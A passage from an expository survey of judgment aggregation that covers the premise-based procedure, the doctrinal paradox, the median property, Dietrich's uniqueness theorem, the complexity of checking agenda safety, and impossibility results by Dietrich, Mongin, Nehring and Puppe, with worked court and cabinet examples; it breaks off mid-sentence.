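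Focal protection and basic protection together lead to dictatorship on almost every agenda, including the court's. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and those whose questions form a single scale, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2%, and so on. Focal protection doesn't lead to dictatorship by itself.

According to Dietrich, almost all the rules in the literature are open to agenda manipulation, in different ways and to different degrees, so the premise-based procedure is not unusual in this respect. In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) replace independence with a weaker condition. If an agenda divides into logically unconnected parts, the group's result on the whole agenda must be the same as if it had decided each part separately. The premise-based procedure meets this condition when the premises are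 logically independent. An agenda setter then can't change the verdict on liability by adding an unrelated question about the court's budget, but may still be able to change it by rewording the questions about the contract.

### The objection from neutrality

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, criticise the procedure for giving some propositions priority over others. They think a rule should treat all issues equally, because any priority among them would be arbitrary.

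Everaere and colleagues use a different kind of neutrality from the one in List and Pettit's theorem. In their example, seven people vote on a, b, and "not a or not b". Five accept a, five accept b, and four accept "not a or not b". All three have majorities, but they can't all be true, so the group accepts a and b and drops the third, which has the least support. A fourth, unrelated proposition with the same four supporters would pass, because it doesn't conflict with anything. List and Pettit's condition forbids treating two propositions with the same supporters differently, but Everaere and colleagues think the different treatment is right in this case.

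They also concede that neutrality must give way when the group has further information, such as an existing division into premises and conclusions. The objection is therefore much weaker against using the procedure in courts, because contract law supplies such a division. A judge can justify a finding of liability by pointing to the contract and the breach, but she can't show that there was a contract by pointing out that the defendant is liable.

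Slavkovik gives a broader reply in *Not all judgment aggregation should be neutral*. Groups use judgment aggregation to settle several kinds of questions at once, such as which goals to pursue and which beliefs support them. Goals, unlike beliefs, can be treated as preferences, so there is no general reason to handle the two the same way.

The objection is stronger where no division exists, but neutral rules may not help. In the judges' table, p, q and "not (p and q)" have two votes each, so we can't decide which to drop by comparing their support.

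The results of neutral rules also depend on how the group frames its questions. The distance-based rule gives no proposition priority, and on the court's agenda it produced a three-way tie among the judges' opinions. The same rule selects judge 1's opinion if the agenda contains only p, q and their negations, and judge 2's if it contains only p, "p if and only if q" and their negations. Cariani and colleagues proved that the results of distance-based rules generally depend on the language in this way. A group that uses such a rule doesn't have to choose premises, but its choice of agenda can matter just as much.

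### Who should choose

Premises are best chosen before the case arises, by people with no stake in it. Legislatures and earlier courts choose them for judges when they lay down the elements of a claim, and a university chooses them for a tenure committee when it publishes its criteria. A chair who picks the premises after hearing the members' opinions is the worst placed to do so, because that choice may in effect decide the outcome.

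A group without such rules could choose its own premises. Cariani and colleagues accept that this may work in particular cases but see no guarantee that members will agree. If members disagree and nobody has the authority to decide for them, it is unclear what they could argue about, except perhaps which issues are most urgent.

Voting on the list of premises doesn't help once members know one another's opinions. In the judges' case, each judge would vote for the pair that produces her own opinion, and each pair would get one vote. The group should therefore settle the list before discussing the case, when members can't yet tell whom it will favour.

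Wording can also sway people who have no stake in the outcome. In two experiments on the doctrinal paradox, Bonnefon (2010) showed the same participants both positively and negatively framed sets of judgments. The framing could reverse which procedure they preferred, so the collective verdicts they endorsed varied widely. A group that wants to choose its method on principle would benefit from considering its questions in both forms first.

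Even a careful choice of premises is partly arbitrary. Under legal doctrine, a contract may be an element of liability, but the doctrine may not settle whether judges should vote on the contract or on the offer and the acceptance. In the Bonn case there is no doctrine, and each of the three lists contains sensible questions. If the committee votes on the two moves and sends both institutions to Berlin, the member who wanted to move only the parliament can point out that an equally reasonable list would have produced that outcome instead.

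## When the result is guaranteed to be consistent and complete

A group can choose sensible premises and still reach verdicts on them that contradict one another or leave open the question it met to decide. According to Endriss and colleagues, consistency depends only on the premises, while completeness depends on whether the premises settle every conclusion. A list of premises can guarantee one without the other, so a group has to check both. From here on, the group has an odd number of members, at least three, except where ties are discussed.

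### Contradictions among the premises

The result is consistent exactly when the winning premises are consistent with one another. If the premises can all be true together, everything they entail would be true as well, so deducing the conclusions never introduces a contradiction. Inconsistent premises entail every proposition, so the group would accept each conclusion together with its negation.

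A minimal inconsistent set is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Two examples are {p, not p} and {p, q, not (p and q)}. Every inconsistent set contains a minimal one, which we can find by removing members as long as the rest stays inconsistent. A list of premises has the median property if every minimal inconsistent set of premises and their negations has at most two members. The name comes from the median spaces Nehring and Puppe were studying when they introduced the property. Endriss credits them with proving in 2007 that majority voting gives consistent results for every profile exactly when the median property holds.

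The property is enough to guarantee consistency. Suppose a list has it but the winning premises contradict one another. Then one or two of the winners are inconsistent by themselves. A single self-contradictory proposition can't have won, because no consistent member accepts it. If two winners contradict each other, a majority accepted each one, and any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member accepted both propositions, which contradicts the procedure's assumption that every member is consistent.

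To see that the property is necessary, suppose the premises and their negations include a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, among them x, y and z. Suppose also that the group splits into three camps of nearly equal size. The first camp accepts everything in the set except x, the second everything except y, and the third everything except z. Each person's judgments are consistent, because removing any one proposition from the set makes it consistent. Only the first camp rejects x, and it contains less than half the group. The same is true of the second camp and y, and of the third camp and z. Each proposition in the set therefore has majority support, so the group's judgments are inconsistent.

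Applying this recipe to {p, q, not (p and q)} with three judges produces the judges' table. Judge 1 leaves out "not (p and q)", judge 2 leaves out q, and judge 3 leaves out p. The limit is two because any two majorities share a member, but three majorities may have no member common to all of them.

### Conclusions left open

The result is always complete if every consistent combination of verdicts on the premises entails, for each conclusion, either that conclusion or its negation. Dietrich and Mongin give an equivalent condition, that every complete and consistent judgment set can be reconstructed from its verdicts on the premises alone.

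A list that fails this test can leave the group without a verdict on some conclusion, even if all the members agree about that conclusion. This happens when every member accepts a combination of verdicts on the premises that doesn't settle the conclusion, because the group then accepts the same combination.

The table applies both tests to three lists for the court and two for the cabinet. The court's agenda is the one used so far. The cabinet's agenda consists of "the country can afford a deficit" (a), "spending on education should be raised" (b), "if a then b" and their negations.

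| Premises | Largest kind of minimal inconsistent set | Always consistent? | Verdicts that leave a conclusion open | Always complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p; q | a premise and its negation | yes | none | yes |
| p; "p and q" | {not p, "p and q"} | yes | not p, not "p and q" | no |
| p; q; "p and q" | {p, q, not "p and q"} | no | none | yes |
| a; "if a then b" | {not a, not "if a then b"} | yes | not a, "if a then b" | no |
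| a; "if a then b"; b | {a, "if a then b", not b} | no | none | yes |

Only the usual list, p and q, passes both tests. All four combinations of answers are possible, and each settles liability.

With p and "p and q" as premises, the judges vote on the contract and on liability. These questions are connected, since nobody can consistently accept liability and deny the contract. Liability therefore never gets more votes than the contract, so the court can't find the defendant liable while denying that there was a contract. In the running case, the court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant is not liable, which together imply that there was no breach. If it finds no contract, however, the votes on the premises don't settle whether there was a breach. Endriss and colleagues use this pair to show that connected propositions can still have the median property. Their agenda doesn't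 include q as a separate question, so the result is complete.

If the procedure treats p, q and "p and q" all as premises, the group votes on the whole agenda and has nothing left to deduce. The doctrinal paradox can then recur among the premises, because majorities may accept p and accept q but reject "p and q".

The cabinet's premises, a and "if a then b", can instead leave the result incomplete. In ordinary propositional logic, "if a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. The verdicts on the two premises therefore settle b except in the case already described, where the cabinet rejects a and accepts the conditional.

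Adding b to the ballot would fix the incompleteness, but the result could then be contradictory. With the votes described earlier, the cabinet would accept a and the conditional but reject b. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes the same pattern among three experts who judge whether greenhouse gas concentrations will be high in 2050, whether such concentrations would leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free, and whether the ocean will be ice-free.

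Adding a premise can help with completeness but never with consistency. The extra verdict may settle an open conclusion and never reopens a settled one. But every existing minimal inconsistent set remains, and the new premise may create a larger one. A group with no premises decides nothing, so it never contradicts itself, while a group that votes on its whole agenda settles every proposition but risks the original paradox. The group therefore needs enough premises to settle the agenda without introducing larger minimal inconsistent sets.

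The results of both tests also depend on what "if" means. Under the reading just used, a minister who denies that the country can afford a deficit must accept "if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on education", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. In everyday speech she could reject both, by saying that the country can't afford a deficit and that the money shouldn't go to education even if it could. Dietrich and Mongin point out that a and the conditional are logically independent in most logics designed for such conditionals. This makes the accepted premises less likely to contradict each other. But in many of these logics, rejecting a conditional implies nothing about the decision, so the cabinet could be left without an answer more often.

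### Logically independent premises

Premises are logically independent if every combination of yes and no answers to them is consistent. Independent premises always have the median property, because a set of these premises and their negations can be inconsistent only if it contains both a premise and its negation. Premises can also have the median property without being independent. For example, p and "p and q" have it, but accepting "p and q" while rejecting p is inconsistent.

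For groups of odd size, consistency requires only the median property, but an even-sized group that breaks ties in favour of the negated proposition needs a stronger condition. Suppose two of four ministers accept a but reject "if a then b", and the other two reject a and therefore accept the conditional. Both votes are tied, so the cabinet accepts "not a" and "not (if a then b)". These contradict each other, because the conditional can be false only if a is true. This cannot happen if the premises are logically independent, because then no combination of verdicts on them is contradictory.

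Dietrich proved in 2006 that with logically independent premises, the procedure always gives consistent results. If the premises also settle everything on the agenda, the results are always complete. If in addition the group has an odd number of members, the premise-based procedure is the only rule that meets five conditions. Universal domain and anonymity are the same as in List and Pettit's theorem, so the rule must work for every profile and give no member's opinion special weight. The other three are:

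- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgment set is always complete and consistent.
- **Systematicity on premises:** if the supporters of one premise in one profile are the same people as the supporters of another premise in another profile, the group gives both premises the same verdict. For this purpose the negation of a premise counts as a premise too.
- **Monotonicity on premises:** if the group accepts a premise, it still accepts it when one more member comes round to it.

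After the votes on the premises are counted and any ties are broken, the group has accepted either each premise or its negation, but not both. Because the premises are logically independent, any such selection is consistent, and deducing the conclusions from it preserves consistency. If the premises settle the agenda, the result is also complete, because the deduction answers every remaining question.

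To prove that no other rule meets the five conditions, take any rule that does. By anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a premise depends only on how many members accept it, and in the same way for every premise. So we can describe how the rule treats premises by a function g, where g(k) is 1 if the group accepts a premise with k supporters and 0 if the group rejects it. Monotonicity means that g never falls as k rises.

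When k members accept a premise, the other n − k accept its negation. The group must accept exactly one of the two, so

g(k) + g(n − k) = 1.

In a group of five, for example, this gives three equations:

g(0) + g(5) = 1, g(1) + g(4) = 1, g(2) + g(3) = 1.

In each pair, one value is 0 and the other is 1, and since g never falls as support grows, the smaller number of supporters must get the 0. The group therefore rejects a premise with fewer than three supporters and accepts one with three or more, which is majority voting. The same reasoning works for any odd n. Since the premises settle everything else, the group's judgments on the premises determine its conclusions if the result must be consistent and complete.

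This part of the proof doesn't use logical independence. So for an odd-sized group, the procedure is also the only such rule whenever the list of premises has the median property and settles the agenda.

In an even-sized group, by contrast, no rule meets all five conditions. If exactly half the members accept a premise, the equation becomes g(n/2) + g(n/2) = 1, which has no solution because g can only be 0 or 1. Any tie-breaking convention must either treat some proposition differently from its negation, which violates systematicity, or favour some members, which violates anonymity.

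Other rules become available if the group drops a condition. Without anonymity, one judge could decide every premise. Without monotonicity, the court could accept a premise exactly when an odd number of judges accept it. In the running case, p and q have two supporters each, so this court would find neither a contract nor a breach. If one of the two judges who accepted the contract had rejected it, the court would have found a contract. This odd rule never produces a contradiction when the premises are logically independent, but it can when they are, for example, p and "p and q". Suppose one judge denies the contract, another accepts both contract and breach, and the third accepts only the contract. "Not p" and "p and q" then have one supporter each, so the court accepts both. The median property guarantees consistency only if any two winning coalitions overlap, as majorities do.

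Systematicity is the condition a court has most reason to question. It requires the court to treat "there was a contract" and "there was no contract" alike, so neither needs more votes than the other. In a criminal trial, that would be hard to reconcile with the prosecution's burden of proof. A court that wants a guilty verdict to need more votes than an acquittal can consistently reject the condition.

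Dietrich's theorem also takes the list of premises as given. It applies equally when the premises are p and "p if and only if q", which lead to the opposite verdict on liability in the running case, so the choice of premises still needs a separate justification.

List and Pettit's impossibility theorem imposes anonymity and systematicity on the whole agenda, and no rule satisfies its conditions. Dietrich changes these conditions only slightly, by restricting systematicity to the premises and adding monotonicity, and exactly one rule then satisfies them.

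### The standard safe design

A group can pass both tests without checking any inconsistent sets if every atomic proposition is on the agenda and serves as a premise, as in the version of the procedure described earlier. Endriss calls this the most common set of assumptions for the procedure.

In propositional logic, the result is guaranteed to be consistent and complete if the group reaches a verdict on every atomic proposition. Atomic propositions can be true or false in any combination, so the verdicts on them can't conflict. Together, these verdicts determine whether each compound proposition is true or false. If the group doesn't vote on one of the atomic propositions, the result can be incomplete. For example, suppose a court votes on whether there was a contract but not on whether it was breached. If the court finds no contract, it can rule for the defendant, but if it finds one, liability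 stays undecided.

The design assumes that the members know of no connection between the atomic propositions. The eleven technicians, however, knew that component 1, component 3, or both 2 and 4 were faulty. Given that knowledge, "component 1 works", "component 2 works" and "component 3 works" form a minimal inconsistent set of three. Condorcet's paradox arises for the same reason, because the three comparisons in a cycle are separate atomic propositions but no single ranking contains all of them.

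Outside such cases the design is safe, but the selected premises may not be the reasons for the decision, as the smoking example showed. Dietrich and Mongin regard premises that settle the whole agenda as exceptional. For example, when a premise is a rule linking a reason to a decision, rejecting it often leaves the decision open. This problem does not arise with contract doctrine when the court takes the doctrine as fixed, because its "if and only if" determines the decision for every combination of findings.

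### How hard it is to check

With three or four premises, anyone can check the median property by listing the possible combinations of answers. But small changes in wording matter, and it is easy to miss one. Suppose a court votes on p, on q, and on a compound proposition that also involves r and s, which are not on the ballot:

- If the compound is "(p or r) and s", the premises are logically independent. Whatever the answers on p and q, suitable values of r and s can make the compound true or false.
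- If it is "p or r", the premises aren't independent, because accepting p rules out rejecting "p or r". They still have the median property, since the conflict involves only two propositions.
- If it is "(p and q) or r", the median property fails. Accepting p and q and rejecting the compound is contradictory, but any two of these judgments are compatible.

Endriss and colleagues proved that, for long lists of complicated premises, checking the median property is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times they alternate between "for every" and "there is some". The typical Π₂ᵖ problem is to decide whether, for every way of fixing some variables, there is some way of fixing the others that makes a given formula true.

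The test for logical independence also has the form "for every, there is some". For every combination of answers on the other premises, there must be some way for a compound premise to be true and some way for it to be false. Endriss and colleagues showed that checking this stronger property is just as hard as checking the median property. Their proof turns any problem of this form into an agenda that passes the test exactly when the answer to the problem is yes.

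Even verifying a counterexample takes work. Suppose someone claims that a list fails because of an inconsistent set of ten propositions that contains no inconsistent set of one or two. To confirm this, we have to establish that the ten can't all be true, that each can be true on its own, and that each of the 45 pairs can be true together. Each of these 56 questions is a satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in NP. Finding a counterexample is harder still. With 20 premises, there are about 3.5 billion ways to accept some, reject some and leave out the rest, and any of the resulting sets might be a minimal inconsistent one.

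Π₂ᵖ contains NP and the class for which finding the winner under the distance-based rule is complete. So in the worst case, checking whether majority voting on a list is safe is at least as hard as finding that winner. Most computer scientists believe the safety check is strictly harder, but nobody has proved this.

Endriss and colleagues don't think these results make the task hopeless. They suggest using solvers for "for every, there is some" formulas. They also suggest answer set programming, which describes a hard search problem as logical rules and lets a solver find the solutions. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Agenda Safety in Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, de Haan and Szeider (2016) study which features of an agenda make the check hard, and argue that such analysis can lead to practical algorithms.

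The difficulty matters little for a court applying a settled doctrine, because the court has few premises and needs to check them only once. It matters more for networks of software agents, which may face a new agenda for each joint decision.

### When the premises fail

If a list of premises lacks the median property, switching to a different voting rule rarely guarantees a consistent and complete result. Nehring and Puppe proved that for any such list, a dictatorship is the only monotonic rule that is always consistent and complete, decides each premise from the votes on that premise, and applies the same standard to every premise.

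To see why, suppose the court in the judges' table votes on p, q and "p and q", and that judges 1 and 2 together can get any premise accepted, as can judges 1 and 3. Then p and q both pass, so to stay consistent the court must accept "p and q", which only judge 1 accepts. Judge 1 can therefore get a premise accepted alone, and since the same standard applies to every premise, judge 1 can get all of them accepted. In larger groups, the same argument shows that whenever two coalitions can each get a premise accepted, so can the members they share. Repeating the argument reduces the winning coalition to one person.

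The group can escape this result by relaxing one of the conditions. It could require more than a simple majority and accept that some premises will stay undecided. Or it could apply the distance-based rule to the premises, which makes the verdict on each premise depend on the votes on the others. For the list p, q and "p and q", the veto rule from the first section also works, but it makes it very hard to find for the plaintiff.

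It is often simpler to remove a premise and deduce it from the others, but the choice of premise matters. Dropping "p and q" leaves the court with the usual premises, but if it drops q instead, the remaining premises can't always settle whether there was a breach.

A group can also keep its premises and look at how its members voted. Endriss describes a condition called value restriction, due to Dietrich and List, under which majority voting is consistent even on a list that fails the test. Value restriction requires every minimal inconsistent set of two or more propositions to contain two that no member accepts together. If both of these won a majority, at least one member would have to accept both, which the condition rules out. On the court's list, the condition holds unless some judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract, and another accepts only the breach. With three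 judges, it therefore fails only in the six profiles that lead to the paradox. But a group can't know whether the condition holds until it has seen the votes, so it needs a fallback.

Incomplete results call for different remedies. Dietrich argues that when the relevant propositions fail to settle a question, somebody has usually misjudged which propositions are relevant. For example, even if the cabinet can't afford a deficit, education spending may be justified because school buildings are unsafe, or because the money could come from another department. The cabinet could add such reasons to its premises, along with rules that link them to the decision, and check the longer list again. Replacing "if a then b" with "a if and only if b" would also settle the question, but it would commit the cabinet to the view that only being able to afford a deficit matters, which its members may not believe.

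The cabinet could also vote directly on whatever the premises leave open, as Dietrich proposes in his later work on relevance. If it has accepted "not a" and "if a then b", it can accept either b or "not b" without contradiction. But contradictions can arise when several conclusions are open at once. Suppose the premises leave open whether to spend more on schools, on universities, and on both. Three separate majority votes could approve each increase and reject the combination, which is the doctrinal paradox again. To avoid this, the cabinet has to decide the open questions one at a time and treat each answer as binding on later ones.

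## When the result overrides what members think of the conclusion

A list of premises can pass both tests and still give a result that almost nobody in the group agrees with. For example, if 50 members of a group of 101 accept only p, 50 accept only q, and one accepts both, each premise passes by 51 votes to 50. The group therefore accepts the conclusion "p and q", which a direct vote would have rejected by 100 to 1.

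When two premises, p and q, settle the agenda and the number of members is odd, at least one member always agrees with the group's conclusion. The group's verdicts on p and q each have majority support, and any two majorities share at least one member. That member agrees with the group on both premises and therefore on everything that follows from them. So the group can reach a conclusion that all but one of its members reject, but it can't reject a proposition that everyone accepts.

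Ties remove this protection. Suppose two of four members accept only p, the other two accept only q, and the group settles ties in favour of the negated proposition. The group then rejects both p and q, so it also rejects "p or q", which all four members accept.

With three premises, the group can override everyone without any ties. Endriss and colleagues give this example:

| | p | q | r | p or q or r |
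|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Premise-based verdict | no | no | no | no |

Any two of the winning verdicts share a supporter. Member 3, for example, rejects both p and q. But three majorities may have no member in common, and here nobody rejects all three premises.

The result can override members' views of the conclusion even when every premise passes by a large margin. Suppose a conclusion is true if and only if eleven premises are all true, and each of eleven members rejects a different premise. Every premise passes by ten votes to one, so the group adopts a conclusion that all eleven members reject.

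A court can run into the problem with only two questions of fact if it also votes on the law. Suppose three judges vote on whether the defendant broke the contract, whether he had an excuse, and whether the law requires compensation for a breach without an excuse. One judge thinks there was no breach, another thinks there was an excuse, and the third thinks the law requires no compensation. All three would award the plaintiff nothing. But the judges vote two to one that there was a breach, two to one that there was no excuse, and two to one that the law requires compensation, so the court orders the defendant to pay.

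### How often the procedures disagree

The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give different verdicts on "p and q" exactly when the doctrinal paradox occurs. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often this happens if each member's views are drawn independently from the same probabilities. (The published version is *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List 2005).)

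Suppose there are three members, and each is equally likely to accept both premises, only p, only q, or neither. The procedures then disagree in the six profiles out of 64 counted earlier, in which one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. No other profile will do, because the premises need at least four yes votes between them, and a second member who accepted both would carry "p and q" in a direct vote. Each profile has probability ¼ × ¼ × ¼, so

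probability of disagreement = 6 × (¼)³ = 6/64 ≈ 9.4%.

The rate rises to 21.6% for eleven members and approaches 25% in large groups. In a large group where all combinations of views are equally likely, each premise has about an even chance of winning a majority, independently of the other, so both win about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so "p and q" almost always loses a direct vote.

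The figure of 25% depends heavily on the assumption that all four combinations are equally likely. These are some of List's results for other probabilities:

| Chance of accepting both / only p / only q / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
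| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

As the group grows, the actual shares of opinion get close to the expected ones. Disagreement becomes practically certain if each premise has more than half the expected support but fewer than half the members are expected to accept both. It becomes very rare if either premise has less than half the expected support, or if more than half the members are expected to accept both. In the fourth row of the table, 51% are expected to accept both, so the rate of disagreement eventually falls toward zero, but it is still above a quarter with 1,001 members.

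Adding premises widens the range in which the procedures disagree. If 90% of members accept each of ten premises, and their views on one premise are unrelated to their views on the others, only about 35% accept all ten. A large group would then almost always accept each of the ten premises but reject their conjunction in a direct vote. But people's views on connected questions are often correlated. If the members who accept p are the same ones who accept q, the two procedures never disagree.

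There is little evidence on how often real groups are in this position. List cites a study of three related environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters approved two and rejected the third, but less than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. This would have been a doctrinal paradox if the state had also asked voters about the winning combination as a whole, but no further decision depended on the three results.

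Overriding a unanimous group is rarer. With three members and all eight combinations of views on p, q and r equally likely, the procedure rejects "p or q or r" against everyone's judgment in 6 of 512 profiles, or 1.2%. Large groups with such scattered opinions would hardly ever be unanimous. With 101 members, the chance that all accept "p or q or r" is about one in 700,000. The risk is greater when something guarantees agreement on the conclusion. The eleven technicians, for example, all knew that the system had a fault, but their majority verdicts on the four components implied that it had none.

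### When independence and unanimity can't be combined

A group might try to avoid these overrides by replacing majority voting on the premises with another rule. In a 2010 paper, Dietrich and Mongin investigated when this is possible. They require independence only on the premises, but unanimity preservation on the whole agenda, including the conclusions. They regard the requirement on the conclusions as a very modest form of the conclusion-based approach, since members' own conclusions count only when everyone agrees on them.

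Whether a rule can meet both requirements depends on three conditions. In these conditions, "premise" includes the negation of a premise. Their names are added here for convenience.

- **Conflict:** some minimal inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda contains at least three premises.
- **Reversal:** some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its premises are replaced by their negations.
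- **Chain:** a chain of conditional entailments leads from every premise to every other. One premise conditionally entails another if it entails it with the help of other propositions on the agenda. These helpers must be consistent with the first premise and must not entail the second without it.

If all three conditions hold and the group has at least three members, the only complete and consistent rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships on the premises, in which one member decides every premise. If the group may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from what it has accepted, the rule must be an oligarchy on the premises, in which the group accepts a premise exactly when every member of a fixed set accepts it. If any condition fails, other rules are available.

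In each of the first three rows of this table, exactly one condition fails.

| Premises | Conclusions | Conflict | Reversal | Chain | A rule that meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p; q | "p and q"; "p if and only if q" | no | yes | yes | majority voting on the premises |
| p; q; r | "an odd number of p, q and r are true" | yes | no | yes | accept a premise if an odd number of members accept it |
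| p; q; r | "p or q or r" | yes | yes | no | accept a premise if at least one member accepts it |
| p; q; r | "p and q and r"; "p or q or r" | yes | yes | yes | dictatorship only |

The conflict condition fails in the first row because there are only two premises, and no minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions contains both a premise and its negation. It holds for "p or q or r" because the set {not p, not q, not r, "p or q or r"} is minimal inconsistent. The condition can also fail with three premises, for example if the conclusions are "p and q" and "q and r", each of which depends on only two of the premises.

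An agenda with the conclusion "p and q" meets the reversal condition, because replacing p and q by their negations in the inconsistent set {p, q, not "p and q"} gives {not p, not q, not "p and q"}, which is consistent. An agenda whose conclusion is that an odd number of premises are true fails the condition, because changing two answers never turns an odd number into an even one. If the group has an odd number of members, this second agenda therefore allows the odd-number rule from the previous section, which violates monotonicity. If the group also demands monotonicity on the premises, the reversal condition is no longer needed, and only dictatorships remain.

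The chain condition fails for "p or q or r" because accepting one premise never forces the group to accept or reject another. Rejecting premises can force it to accept another, since a group that accepts "p or q or r" and rejects p and q must accept r. The group can therefore apply a lower standard for accepting premises than for rejecting them. If one supporter is enough to accept a premise, then whenever everyone accepts "p or q or r", the group accepts at least one of p, q and r.

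For "p and q and r", the group can instead accept a premise only if everyone does. With both conclusions on the agenda, one supporter would have to be enough to accept a premise and one opponent enough to reject it. Both rules can't hold if two people who have a say disagree about a premise, so only one person can have a say.

### Why one member ends up deciding

We can follow the proof on this last agenda. A set of members is a winning coalition for a premise if the group accepts the premise whenever exactly those members do. Suppose C is a winning coalition for p. Suppose also that everyone accepts r and rejects "p and q and r", while the members of C accept p and reject q, and everyone else rejects p and accepts q. The group accepts r and rejects the conjunction because everyone does, and it accepts p because C is winning. It must therefore reject q, although only the members of C reject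 it, so C is also a winning coalition for "not q". Similar links connect all the premises, so the same coalitions win on every premise.

Next, take two winning coalitions, C and D. Let C accept p, let D accept q, and let everyone accept r except those in both coalitions. Nobody accepts all three premises, so everyone rejects "p and q and r", and the group must reject it too. But the group accepts p and q, so it has to reject r. Only the members in both coalitions reject r, so the overlap of C and D is also a winning coalition.

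The overlap of all winning coalitions is therefore winning. It can't be empty, because the group never accepts what everyone rejects. If it had two or more members, we could divide the group into two parts that each contained some of them. One part would win, because the group must accept either a premise or its negation. But that part wouldn't contain the whole overlap, as every winning coalition must. The overlap is thus a single person, and the group always follows that person on the premises.

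If the premises also determine every other proposition on the agenda, that person dictates all of the group's judgments. Otherwise, the group can still decide some conclusions in another way.

### What this means for majority voting

Majority voting treats all premises alike, and extra support for a premise never causes it to be rejected. Dietrich and Mongin proved that, among rules with these two properties, the conflict condition alone ensures that only dictatorships and oligarchies always respect unanimous judgments. Majority voting is neither, so when the condition holds, it must override a unanimous judgment in some cases.

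In their 2007 draft, Dietrich and Mongin show how to find such a profile. The three camps from the proof about the median property work if each camp rejects a different premise from the minimal inconsistent set and accepts everything else in it. A majority then accepts each premise in the set, and everyone accepts the other propositions in it, but the group can't accept them all because the set is inconsistent.

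If the condition fails, majority voting on the premises never overrides a unanimous view of the conclusion, provided the group has an odd number of members and the premises give a complete and consistent result. Suppose the group rejected a conclusion that everyone accepted. The conclusion would then contradict at most two of the winning premises taken together. Some member would belong to the majority for each of those premises and also accept the conclusion, so that member's judgments would be inconsistent.

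A group can therefore check in advance whether its procedure could override a unanimous judgment. This cannot happen with only two premises. It can happen in a tenure committee with criteria for research, teaching and service, because {research, teaching, service, "no tenure"} is a minimal inconsistent set with three premises. It can also happen in the court that votes on breach, excuse and the rule connecting them. Dietrich and Mongin take the court's case as a sign that the doctrinal paradox is hard to escape.

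### Demanding independence on the conclusions too

Dietrich and Mongin's theorem covers any choice of premises. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, had already proved a version in which the premises are the atomic propositions. Earlier theorems had derived dictatorship from independence on the whole agenda, sometimes without a unanimity condition. Mongin found this puzzling because the standard proof of Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting on ranked options, needs both independence and unanimity. His version separates the effects of independence and unanimity. The agenda with "p and q and r" and "p or q or r" meets the theorem's requirements, but removing any of its propositions would violate them.

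Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, impose stronger conditions on truth-functional agendas, in which the answers on the premises always determine the answers on the conclusions. They require independence and monotonicity for the conclusions as well as the premises. They also require that, for each consistent judgment set, some profile leads the group to adopt it.

With logically independent premises, non-dictatorial rules then exist only on conjunctive agendas. An agenda with one conclusion is conjunctive if exactly one combination of answers on the premises makes the conclusion true, or exactly one makes it false. "P and q" is true in only one case, "p or q" is false in only one case, and "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Only dictatorial rules exist for "p if and only if q", which is true in two cases and false in two, and for "p and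 (q or r)", which is true in three cases and false in five.

Even on conjunctive agendas, the only possible rules are oligarchies, though in a slightly different sense from Dietrich and Mongin's. The group has a default answer to every question and departs from it only if all the oligarchs agree. For "p and q", the default is to reject both premises and the conclusion, as under the veto rule. For "if p then q", the default is to reject p and accept q.

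If an agenda has several conclusions, their defaults must also be compatible. "If p then q" requires a default of accepting q, while "if q then r" requires a default of rejecting it, so an agenda with both conclusions allows only dictatorship. "If p then r" and "if q then r" are compatible, because both require a default of accepting r. Nehring and Puppe proved that even if connections between the premises are allowed, non-dictatorial rules exist only on conjunctive agendas whose premises are in effect independent.

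Which procedures a group can use depends heavily on what it demands for its conclusions. On the agenda p, q and "p if and only if q", only dictatorship satisfies Nehring and Puppe's conditions. But if the group merely wants to respect unanimity on the conclusion, it can use majority voting on p and q, because there are only two premises.

Dokow and Holzman dropped monotonicity and found a short test that works for any agenda of yes-or-no questions. As Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, states the result, if any non-dictatorial rule satisfies independence, preserves unanimity and always gives a consistent result, then one of three simple kinds of rule does so:

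- three members decide every question by majority vote;
- three members accept a proposition exactly when an odd number of them accept it;
- two members decide, with some propositions needing both votes and others needing only one.

The court's agenda passes because two judges can decide it if every finding for the plaintiff needs both votes. The agenda with "p if and only if q" passes because of the odd-number rule, which Nehring and Puppe exclude by requiring monotonicity. An agenda with both "p and q" and "p or q" fails. The premise-based procedure still respects unanimity on this last agenda, since the agenda has two premises, but it gives up independence on the conclusions to do so.

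### Tolerating rare contradictions

All these theorems require the rule to be consistent for every profile. A group might accept a small risk of contradiction in order to decide each question by a separate vote. With majority voting the risk is too large, since in large groups with equally likely views it produces contradictory results a quarter of the time, but perhaps another rule would do better.

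Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, looked for such rules on the agenda p, q, "p and q". The rules that satisfy independence and never contradict themselves are easy to list. They either always reject one of the premises and the conclusion, or they let the same oligarchy decide all three questions. Nehama proved that an independent rule that almost never contradicts itself must almost always agree with one of these. If the rule gives a contradiction in at most a fraction ε of profiles for n members, then it differs from some rule on the list in less than

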